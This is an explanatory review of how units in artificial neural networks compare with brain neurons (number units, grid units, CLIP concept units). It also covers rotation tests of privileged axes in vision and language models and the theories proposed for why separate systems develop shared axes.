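A number neuron fires most when an animal sees a particular number of items. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* gives the example of a neuron that fires most for five items and progressively less as the number moves away from five. To find number units, researchers show a network pictures of dots and look for units whose responses peak at a particular number in the same way. They vary the dots' sizes and arrangement so that they don't mistake a unit that responds to, say, the total dark area for a number unit.

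*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* applied this test to a network trained only to classify images. About 10 per cent of the units in its top layers preferred a particular number, and some preferred empty displays. Recordings from animals with no training in number found a similar proportion of number neurons, roughly 10 per cent. Like those neurons, the units were tuned more broadly to larger numbers, so their responses distinguished two dots from three more clearly than eight from nine.

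These similarities are a stricter test than a simple preference, but a similar percentage does not show which unit corresponds to which neuron. The percentage also depends on the statistical threshold.

A peak at a certain number is also easy to build from simpler parts. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes studies that found number units in both trained and untrained networks, and in which the peaks could come from adding units whose activity rises with number to units whose activity falls. For example:

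| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falling unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The sum peaks at three dots although neither input does, and the network produces this peak without counting. Number neurons in the brain may arise the same way, but the peak alone is not evidence that they do.

A network can also represent number without such peaks. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network that Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained to reconstruct pictures of up to 32 objects. The activity of some of its units changed steadily with the number of objects, much like that of neurons found in the parietal cortex of animals. Whether a network has "number units" therefore depends partly on whether a researcher looks for peaks or slopes.

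### Grid units and grid cells

The entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, contains *grid cells*. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at one of many points that form a regular triangular grid across the floor. These cells probably help the animal with *path integration*, which is keeping track of its position by adding up its movements. Grid cells form a few groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' firing patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

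Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated square arena. The network received its speed and turning as inputs and had to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which is active near one location. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 resembled grid cells.

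The test was a *gridness score*. A researcher maps a unit's average output at each place, correlates the map with shifted copies of itself, and then rotates the resulting picture. A triangular grid looks the same after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. If r with a number is the correlation after a turn of that many degrees, the usual score is

gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

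Banino and colleagues counted a unit as grid-like if its score was higher than expected from maps in which they had shuffled the unit's active patches. The spacings of the grids clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, and the ratio between neighbouring clusters, about 1.5, is within the range found in rodents. The result was repeatable, with an average of 23 per cent of units being grid-like over 100 training runs. But no grid-like units appeared without regularisation such as dropout, which randomly silenced half of the layer's units at each step.

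In their review of the theory, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) mention concerns that these units are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise consists of blobs of similar size, and in a small arena a few blobs can easily form a roughly triangular pattern.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks of varying design on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit with a high gridness score. Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the form of the target output. Networks trained to output coordinates, or to reproduce place cells with simple bell-shaped responses, developed no grids. Grids did appear when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred location,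 but only for particular settings.

The ring matters because it favours a particular spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the Fourier transform, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves. For a bell curve of height α_E and width σ_E, minus a wider one of height α_I and width σ_I, the strength at spatial frequency k is proportional to

α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

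Without the second term, the strength is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity with no pattern. The second term mainly removes low frequencies, so with suitable heights and widths the maximum moves to a frequency above zero and a regular pattern can form. The programmer's choice of ring therefore partly determines the grid. In the experiments, the width of the target responses also set the spacing of the grid, and almost every network had only one module. Real place cells have no ring, and the areas where they respond vary in size and number from cell to cell. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

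Dorrell and Whittington accept the objection to the unrealistic place cells but think the need for fine-tuning does not rule out the models, because the brain could use the right settings. They argue that grids emerge when a network has to track position efficiently with non-negative activity, and that several modules emerge when the training objective rewards distinguishing positions that the network would otherwise confuse. Schaeffer and other colleagues later obtained several modules with such an objective. These results make grid units a plausible solution under the right constraints, but they do not support the stronger claim that learning path integration is enough to produce them. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, so a grid pattern alone is poor evidence that a unit tracks position.

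Grid units can also play a different causal role from grid cells. Selectively disrupting grid cells in mice impairs path integration. But Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which standard recurrent networks could track position without their grid units, because the networks relied on other units that were active in parallel bands across the arena. However, Banino and colleagues found that silencing grid-like units impaired their agent's navigation towards a goal, so the role of grid units may depend on the network and the task.

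The name still had some practical value. In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a 2018 post about the same work, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues write that research on grid cells made their agent easier to interpret because it suggested what to look for. Using a shared name this way is reasonable, as long as researchers then test what the units do in the network.

### Multimodal units and concept cells

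CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI researchers found that some of its units respond to the same subject in very different forms. The best-known one responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". The researchers compared these *multimodal units* to concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described one such cell in a neurosurgery patient. It fired in response to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name.

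In both cases, the label is based on responses that persist despite a large change in appearance. This is a stronger test than a localizer because a photograph and a written name have almost no visual features in common. But a unit can pass this test and still respond to other things. The Spider-Man unit also responds to pictures of ordinary spiders, so it may represent a group of associated things more than a single character.

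It is harder to check what else a concept cell responds to than to check the same for a unit in CLIP. Researchers can search millions of pictures for those that excite the unit, but they can show a patient only a hundred or so in a typical session. Suppose a cell responds to pictures of one person but not to pictures of 100 other randomly chosen subjects. It could still respond to 3 per cent of all subjects, because a cell that did so would respond to none of the 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, 3 per cent would be 300 of them.

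The two may also differ in how their responses change between subjects. Many neurons in the medial temporal lobe seem to respond most in the middle of a range, while a weighted sum keeps rising. Pictures that gradually change from one person into another, or that exaggerate a person's features, could reveal this difference, while a few pictures of a famous face might excite both equally. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same graded pictures and written names to CLIP and to patients, then correlating the responses of individual units and neurons on held-out subjects.

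## Testing whether individual axes matter by rotating them

When a unit matches a neuron, a random mixture of units might have matched it just as well. Arend and colleagues checked for this by rotating a layer's axes at random, and Higgins and colleagues by replacing neurons with random averages of neurons. The scores dropped in both cases. Later researchers extended this check by rotating one system by increasing amounts and searching for the rotation that gives the best match. Native axes are *privileged* if they agree with another system, or with a feature of the input, better than randomly rotated axes do.

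### How the test works

De Varda and colleagues' version of the test starts with two tables, X and Y, of two systems' responses to the same stimuli. They use semi-matching on a training set to pair each column of Y with a column of X, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The native score is the average correlation of these pairs on held-out stimuli.

They then draw a random rotation Q, turn the axes of X part of the way, and repeat the matching from the beginning. The rotated table is XQ^α, where

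Q^α = exp(α log Q)

and exp and log are the matrix versions of the exponential and the logarithm. In two dimensions this is simple. If Q turns the axes by 80 degrees, Q^0.25 turns them by 20. In more dimensions, a rotation consists of turns in several separate planes, and Q^α multiplies the angle of each turn by α. The native axes correspond to α = 0 and a fully random rotation to α = 1. De Varda and colleagues test eleven values of α for each of ten random rotations and average the results.

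Last, the researchers learn the best rotation, Q\*. They write it as exp(S), where each entry of S is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so they can start from S = 0, which gives the native axes, and gradually adjust the entries to raise the matching score. They then score Q\* on held-out stimuli.

Suppose a network has a face unit and a car unit that vary independently and equally, and a brain has two neurons with the same tuning. On the network's original axes, each neuron correlates perfectly with its best partner, so the score is 1. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees lowers the score to 0.87, and rotating them by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71. At 90 degrees the score returns to 1 because the two axes have swapped places. With many units, a random rotation almost never comes close to such a swap. For 768 independent units, a neuron's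 best partner after a random rotation would typically correlate with it at only about 0.12.

If the score stays the same at every α, the native axes are arbitrary for that comparison, though the two systems may still have the same geometry. If the score drops, the native axes are privileged. If the score on the native axes also equals the score for Q\*, de Varda and colleagues call the axes fully canonical, meaning that no rotation can improve on them. But the search for Q\* might miss the best rotation, so the score for Q\* is only a lower bound on what rotation can achieve.

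The test rotates only X, but the result also depends on the axes of Y. If Y's axes were already random, rotating X would make no difference on average. A drop therefore means that the two sets of axes line up. When Y is a list of features instead of a second system, a drop means that individual units tend to correspond to those features. These are separate findings, since an axis can recur in every network without having a meaning anyone can name.

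Some researchers prefer comparisons that ignore rotations. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that two networks can encode the same geometry on different axes, and that strict unit matching would make them look more different than they are. Its method can add a learned rotation to the matching, which makes its score much like de Varda and colleagues' ceiling. This makes sense for comparing what information two systems hold, but it removes the difference that the rotation test measures.

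### Vision and hearing

Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the set of 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of the original filters clearly detect edges, but hardly any trace of an edge detector remained after the rotation. CKA and Procrustes analysis nevertheless treat the two sets of filters as equivalent.

They then ran the rotation test, scored with soft matching, on networks that classify small photographs. They compared copies of one design, ResNet20, trained from different random starting weights. They also compared ResNet20 with a different design, VGG16, and compared networks trained on two different sets of photographs with each other. In each comparison the score fell gradually as α increased. The drop in the late layers is more informative, because researchers already knew that networks tend to develop similar edge detectors near the input.

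Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied the test to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference presentation that led to a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used several types of neural data and convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli, covering both vision and hearing. The axes agreed between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The agreement between individuals shows that privileged axes are a property of brains too, not just a side effect of how people build networks.

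De Varda and colleagues used the same method and report that the native axes in these sensory systems came much closer to the best learned rotation than those of language models did. Studying single units in a vision network therefore probably misses less of what the network shares with other systems than studying single units in a language model does.

### Telling models apart

Scores that depend on the axes can also separate models that standard scores rank equally. Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained to classify objects, with fMRI responses from four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. They examined three pathways in the visual cortex: the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which researchers associate with functions such as guiding actions and social perception. Ridge regression gave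 similar rankings across models and pathways. Soft matching gave the convolutional networks higher scores than the transformers in the ventral stream, and gave all four networks higher scores in the ventral stream than in the other two streams.

The second result is expected for networks trained to recognise objects, which supports the stricter score. The difference between designs is harder to interpret because Khosla and Williams compared only the layer just before each network's output. Standard convolutional classifiers usually apply a nonlinearity to each unit in this layer separately, but transformers typically do not. The transformers may therefore contain equally brain-like information that is less well aligned with their units.

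In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) also examined why networks trained on a single task predict all three pathways well. They broke down each pathway's responses into a few dominant components and found clear differences between the pathways in what these components respond to. They report that their axis-sensitive measure, SCA, reveals these differences in finer detail than the usual comparisons of population geometry. Khosla and colleagues likewise found that axis alignment separated models by how well they fit the brain in cases where standard measures did so poorly.

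Requiring positive weights can make an encoding model sensitive to the choice of axes. In the earlier example with face and car units, ridge regression predicted the neuron equally well after the rotation only because one weight could be negative. If weights must be positive, the prediction gets worse after the rotation, so prediction accuracy can distinguish the two sets of axes. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* tests face and scene selectivity and finds that typical encoding analyses cannot distinguish between sets of axes. Its argument supports using few, positive weights, as Prince and colleagues did for face and scene regions.

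### Language models

Language is a harder case for privileged axes because many interpretability researchers assume that language models store features as directions that need not line up with units. De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three were versions of Mamba, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention. The units came from the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers use as input. The researchers gave the models 627 sentences and averaged each unit's output over the words in each sentence.

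To compare models, they paired Pythia-160M, a small model, with each of the other 11 and with a copy trained from a different random start. For the brain comparison, they used fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences in two experiments. The voxels came from the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

| Compared with | Native axes | Random rotation | Comparisons with a drop |
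|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 |
| Voxels, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 |
| Voxels, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 |

Rotation lowers the native score by about 8 per cent between language models, and by 17 and 27 per cent for the brain. The second copy of Pythia matched the first better than any other model did, with a score of 0.30, but rotation lowered that score by a similar amount. So the shared axes do not seem to depend on two models having the same design.

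The correlations with voxels are low partly because the recordings are noisy. In the first experiment, the selected voxels' responses in one session correlated with those in another at 0.089 on average. Most participants completed three sessions, and averaging these would raise the reliability to about 0.23. Even a unit that matched a voxel's true response perfectly would then correlate with the recorded response at only about 0.48. Correcting for this noise raises the native score to roughly 0.14, which means that the best single unit explains about 2 per cent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The second experiment gives a similar figure.

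Because the recordings are of voxels, these results show only that language-model units correspond to preferences that vary by location within the language network. Finding out whether any of these units resembles a single human neuron would require running the same test on recordings of individual neurons made while people read or listen to sentences.

### Linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues next replaced the second system with features that linguists and psychologists use. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a phrase puts something in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems"). The others were people's ratings of 13,372 words on six sensory qualities, such as how strongly a word relates to touch, and three emotional ones, such as pleasantness.

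| Feature | Gain of native axes over random rotation | Models with a gain | Best learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The grammar category combines 12 tasks, and the gain was statistically significant in eight. The gain tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement ("the dogs bark", not "the dogs barks") than for purely structural rules, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

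The scores in the last column are hard for the native axes to match. A rotation can point an axis in any direction, so learning the best rotation for a single feature amounts to finding the best weighted sum of units. A native axis could match that sum only if one unit followed the feature equally well. Still, de Varda and colleagues found that one rotation, learned for all the feature tasks together, scored almost the same as a separate rotation for each. A model could therefore in principle have had one unit for every feature in this set, but training did not produce such units.

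The native axes also concentrate information in fewer units. De Varda and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each feature from all the units, then measured the kurtosis of the weights:

kurtosis = mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / (mean of (w − w̄)²)² − 3

where w̄ is the average weight. The result is 0 for weights that follow a bell curve and about 95 if only one of 100 weights differs from zero. In every model, the kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations. Ridge regression tends to spread weight over similar units, so it would more likely hide this concentration than create it. But the researchers fitted these weights themselves, and the model's own later layers may use the units differently.

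### Axes before and after training

A network's design could create a small preference for the native axes even without training. To check, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different random starts at 29 stages of training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native axes scored 0.003 higher than random rotations on average, which was not a significant difference. By the end of training, the gap was 0.014, and it had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

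In all but the smallest size, the native score between two models peaked early, between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. In the two largest sizes, however, the models' similarity according to RSA rose throughout, which is direct evidence that the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. The models' overall geometry was becoming more alike while their individual units matched less well than at their early peak.

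### How much a small drop matters

The drops for language models are small, but they occur in all 12 models, which gives p = 0.0005, the lowest value that the researchers' statistical test can produce with 12 models. This is strong evidence that the axes are not purely arbitrary. It is weaker than evidence from 12 independent experiments, because every pair in the comparison between models includes Pythia-160M, some models are different sizes of the same design, and all 12 are compared with the same voxels.

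The effect in the second fMRI experiment becomes marginal if the matching counts only positive correlations. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all units share one direction with the same sign. Random rotation produces axes with both signs, which can match more voxels. Their explanation is plausible, and ignoring the sign is reasonable because a unit that falls whenever a voxel rises carries the same information as one that rises with it.

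The shared direction may also help explain why the drops are small. If units were independent, a random rotation would reduce even a perfect match to about 0.12 in a model with 768 units, but the rotated language models still reach 0.25. When much of the variance lies along a few directions, almost any mixture of units reflects them, so the rotated axes remain similar to the original ones and to those of other models. Removing the strongest shared directions before the test would show whether they hide a larger advantage for the native axes.

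The effect can also be compared with the largest gain that rotation could bring. Using all voxels in the language network, the first experiment gives 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the learned optimum. The native axes are therefore about a third of the way from random to optimal, and the second experiment gives nearly the same fraction. This fraction is probably too high. A rotation of 768 axes has 294,528 adjustable angles, and the researchers had only a few hundred sentences to learn it from, so more data would probably raise the optimum.

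The averages also don't show how the advantage is distributed across units. A drop of 0.021 could mean that every unit matches slightly less well after rotation, or that 3 per cent of units fall from 0.95 to 0.25 while the rest do not change. The difference matters a great deal for interpreting single units, because in the second case a few units would be nearly identical across models. A histogram of each unit's loss under rotation would show which case holds.

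### Why language may differ from vision

De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models have to reuse the same units for many purposes, including grammar, word meaning and reasoning. Giving each feature its own unit would reduce interference, but there would be too few units for all the features. They point out that the brain's language regions also seem to handle word meaning and grammar together, so language may lead to more mixed tuning than vision does.

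Superposition could then lower the scores even if two models learn the same features, because, as Longon and colleagues note, different networks may arrange those features differently over their units. Suppose one model has a unit that responds to A + B and another has a unit that responds to A + C, where A, B and C are independent features with equal variance. The two units correlate at only 0.5, although both models may represent all three features.

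The difference may also come from which units the researchers tested. The language results concern the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, while convolutional networks apply one after most layers. Averaging over a whole sentence may also weaken the match for units that respond to one particular word. De Varda and colleagues' proposal about language would be more convincing if the gap remained between similar layers. Researchers could check this by running the rotation test on units that pass through a nonlinearity inside a language model's layers, and on the residual stream of a vision transformer.

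## Why separate systems might develop the same axes

Rotation tests show that separate systems share some of their axes, but not why. An explanation has to account for both why the systems represent the same features and why a feature tends to line up with a single unit instead of a mixture of units.

### Hard tasks and shared geometry

One explanation for the shared features is that hard tasks have few solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this the *contravariance principle* in 2024. Many different rules can separate red squares from blue ones, but a network that must recognise a thousand kinds of object in any pose has far fewer options. Two networks that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other.

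The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the same year, also covers systems with different tasks, such as networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text. As *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes it, networks trained on large and diverse data converge because only one geometry fits a dense enough sample of reality.

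Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. CKA can give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks reach higher best scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the stimuli for one network, recalculated the best score and used the results as a baseline. The rise in CKA with model size then largely disappeared, but stimuli still had similar nearest neighbours in different networks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the best score over layers can itself remove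 the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges.

The hypothesis is harder to support for brains. Mineault notes that networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons' responses, and that this has hardly changed in ten years. Image classifiers that are more than about 70 per cent accurate tend to explain less of it.

Identical geometry would not explain the shared axes, since two networks could have the same geometry on arbitrarily rotated axes. Khosla and Williams call this possibility the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*. Their alternative, the *convergent basis hypothesis*, is that separate networks arrive at similar tuning curves. This would require something to favour one set of axes over its rotations.

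### How nonlinearities can force units to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that nonlinearities can do this under certain conditions. They compare two networks, A and B, whose units apply a ReLU, or a smooth version of it, to a weighted sum of their inputs. Let zᴬ(x) and zᴮ(x) be the lists of these sums in one layer, before the nonlinearity, for an input x. The networks agree linearly at that layer if

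zᴮ(x) = T zᴬ(x) + a for every input x

where T is a table of weights that loses no information and a is a list of constants. Their axes match if each unit in A has its own partner in B whose sum is a fixed multiple of its own.

Suppose A has two units with sums z₁ and z₂, and B has two units with sums z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁. The networks agree linearly, but their axes don't match. Three inputs show what the ReLU does to this agreement:

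| Input | Sums in A | A after ReLU | Sums in B | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, −2 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

In A, each unit's output for input 2 is the average of its outputs for inputs 1 and 3, so the same is true of any weighted sum of A's outputs. B's second unit outputs 0, 0 and 2 for the three inputs. No weighted sum of A's outputs can reproduce that unit, because its output for input 2 is 0 rather than the average, 1. If B's next layer uses that unit, the networks no longer agree linearly there.

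The proof for ReLUs generalises this example. A ReLU's slope changes abruptly where its sum crosses zero, which leaves a kink in the sums of the next layer. The linear map between the networks cannot remove or create kinks, so if the networks agree linearly at two adjacent layers, their kinks must lie in the same places. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the units match. The multiple can be negative, and the two units might then be active for opposite stimuli.

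The argument covers only units that the network *uses*. Inputs must fall on both sides of the unit's zero point, the next layer must give the unit a nonzero weight, and no other unit may have its kink in the same place. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of used units in a layer with which a network of the given design can reach an error of ε or less. If A reaches that error and the layer has d units, then

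share of A's units with a match ≥ m(ε) / d

If the task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60 per cent of them have an exact partner.

This theorem assumes linear agreement at two adjacent layers. Another starts from agreement at the last layer alone and works backwards, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*. Each sum in the last layer is a weighted combination of nonlinear units in the layer below. If both networks produce equivalent sums and their layers are *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit is redundant, normally only one set of units could have produced those sums, so the units in the layer below must match. The same argument then applies to the next layer down. Networks with randomly drawn weights would almost never be exceptions. Trained weights are not random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions.

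Both theorems have versions that tolerate small errors. In the zippering version, the squared error can grow by a factor of L² at each step backwards. With L = 2, five steps can multiply it by 1,024, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful far from the output. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real designs, so the theorems do not yet predict how much agreement an experiment should find.

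### The assumptions in real networks and brains

Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably not tiny in trained networks. Image classifiers have fairly narrow layers for the number of distinctions they must make, and language models keep improving as they grow. This evidence is indirect, because a network can benefit from extra units without needing most of them. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that measuring m/d would require narrowing layers or deleting units and checking how well the network still performs.

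The theory does fit the digit-reading networks of Bertram and colleagues, whose units could be organised in very different ways with almost no change in accuracy. Reading digits is an easy task, so it probably requires few of the available units.

Other results suggest that ordinary training does not meet the conditions. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that even wide image classifiers trained from different random initializations do not converge on the same axes. This does not contradict the theorems, because wide layers have more room for redundant units. The axes agreed more when the networks had identical, frozen early layers, which suggests that agreement in earlier layers also contributes to agreement in later ones.

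*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* reports that separately trained networks similar to AlexNet agree closely before each nonlinearity but much less after it. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities and that the next layer's weights restore the agreement. But if every unit had a counterpart in the other network whose weighted input sum was a positive multiple of its own, the ReLU outputs would agree too. The drop is therefore also evidence that many units lack such a counterpart.

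Brains probably satisfy the assumptions less well. Because T loses no information, linear agreement requires neurons to predict units as well as units predict neurons. Muzellec and Kar found that monkey neurons predict many units poorly, although small samples of neurons may partly explain this. A neuron may also do more than apply one nonlinearity to a weighted sum. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits because they save energy, but present no measurements of this.

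### When an efficient code fixes tuning

Energy costs can also make certain axes special. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, consider a population whose responses z must allow a weighted sum, with weights W, to recover some target values y. The best code solves

minimise (mean of ‖z‖²) + λ‖W‖², with Wz = y and z ≥ 0

where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of squares, and λ sets the cost of large weights relative to high activity. The condition z ≥ 0 is there because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. It applies equally to the output of a ReLU. Without this condition, a rotation of the responses and weights would change neither the cost nor the result, so the tuning of single neurons would be arbitrary. With it, a rotation is possible only if no response becomes negative.

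Take two neurons and two stimuli, and rotate the responses by 20 degrees:

| Tuning | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 1, rotated | Stimulus 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.94, 0.34 | −0.34, 0.94 |
| Overlapping | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.13, 1.11 |

When the neurons have separate tuning, every rotation makes some response negative, so the only permitted change is to swap them. The rotated code is permitted when their tuning overlaps. It is as efficient as the original and preserves the distances between responses, but the first neuron is much more selective and the second less so. If the overlapping code were the best one for some task, its efficiency would not determine how each neuron is tuned.

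The general theorem gives a condition under which all optimal codes contain the same neurons, though possibly in a different order. Roughly, the neurons must be different enough that their joint responses fill something close to a box instead of a narrow region. Dorrell and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and conjecture that it may be necessary. When they apply it to grid cells from two modules, they find that the tuning is fixed unless one module's spatial frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. This may explain why modules use separate cells instead of mixing their patterns within single cells.

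This result connects geometry to tuning more directly than the contravariance theorems do, because it doesn't require two adjacent layers. But it applies to codes with exactly the same optimal geometry, while the geometries of real systems match only approximately. The broader framework also assumes more neurons than stimuli.

Sparse activity affects which units are efficient. Suppose a population represents a single quantity I that is never negative. It could use only ON neurons, whose responses rise with I, or add OFF neurons, whose responses fall. Dorrell and colleagues show that ON neurons alone are best if

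P(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

For a feature that is either present (I = 1) or absent (I = 0), the right-hand side is the probability that it is present. Using only ON neurons is therefore best when the feature is absent more than half the time. Most objects are absent from most photographs, so this kind of efficiency would favour units that respond when an object appears.

### Nonlinearities, optimisers and wiring

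*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) describes element-wise nonlinearities as a fixed frame around which a network's representations tend to organise. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether certain axes also improve performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an objective that either increased or decreased a layer's soft-matching score with a reference network. The networks trained to match were more accurate for every layer, with a larger advantage in deeper layers. However, the soft-matching score also depends on geometry, so lowering the score may have removed useful information instead of only moving it to worse axes.

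Units can specialise even when a layer's output has no nonlinearity. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used regularised regression to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs, then refitted the regression using only the units with the largest weights. In some vision transformers, whose layer outputs have no nonlinearity, a small set of units predicted the responses better than the same number of randomly rotated axes. These units sometimes did as well as the principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. Transformers of the same design had more specialised units when trained on captions or without labels than when trained to classify objects.

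Evidence from only one person suggests a gap in the contravariance theory. Yamins and Nayebi find that their argument holds for a transformer's attention heads and for the units that pass through a nonlinearity inside each layer, but not for the residual stream. Yet de Varda and colleagues found that native axes had a small advantage in the residual stream of language models.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may be part of the explanation. Adam, a common choice for transformers, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the weight. If the gradients for two weights are 3 and 1, plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both equally. If the axes are rotated so that one of them points along the gradient, the gradient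 becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam moves along that axis alone. This is a different direction from before, whereas gradient descent moves in the same direction either way. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* states that if someone rotates a whole network's parameters, trains the network and reverses the rotation, stochastic gradient descent gives the same network as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

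Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, attributed the special axes in a language model to the Adam optimiser after testing other explanations. In a model with 200 million parameters, typically 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a layer's residual stream reached extreme values. These values remained when the researchers replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its error, which was evidence against numerical rounding as the cause. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the computations inside the layers. The extreme values appeared on the axes used for the computations, not on those of the stream, and the model performed as well as the original. This suggests that the special axes are a side effect of training that the model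 does not need.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam's training path depends on the axes, unlike the paths of gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimiser. In one experiment, two transformers started as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of the relevant attention weights differed by 56 per cent. Singh studied weights rather than tuning, but running the rotation test on otherwise identical networks trained with Adam and Muon would show whether the optimiser also changes how well units agree.

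The Adam optimizer could explain why features line up with units, but not why two networks learn the same features. It also can't be the direct cause in brains, though Robinson and Bonner suggest that adjusting each connection separately during learning might have a similar effect there.

The brain may also favour specialised neurons because connections take up space and use energy. A cell that needs one feature can get it from a few specialised neurons, but would need many more connections if the feature were spread over a large population. Robinson and Bonner's networks developed specialised units without any pressure to limit wiring, so this pressure is not generally required, though it may still strengthen specialisation in brains.

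### Shared units in larger models

Dravid and colleagues found that matching units make up a smaller share of larger models, although units might be expected to match more often if larger models converge. The language models they compared had about 40,000 to two million units inside their layers, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit. Over this fiftyfold range, the number of matches rises roughly 7 to 15 times, so their share falls to between a third and a seventh of what it was.

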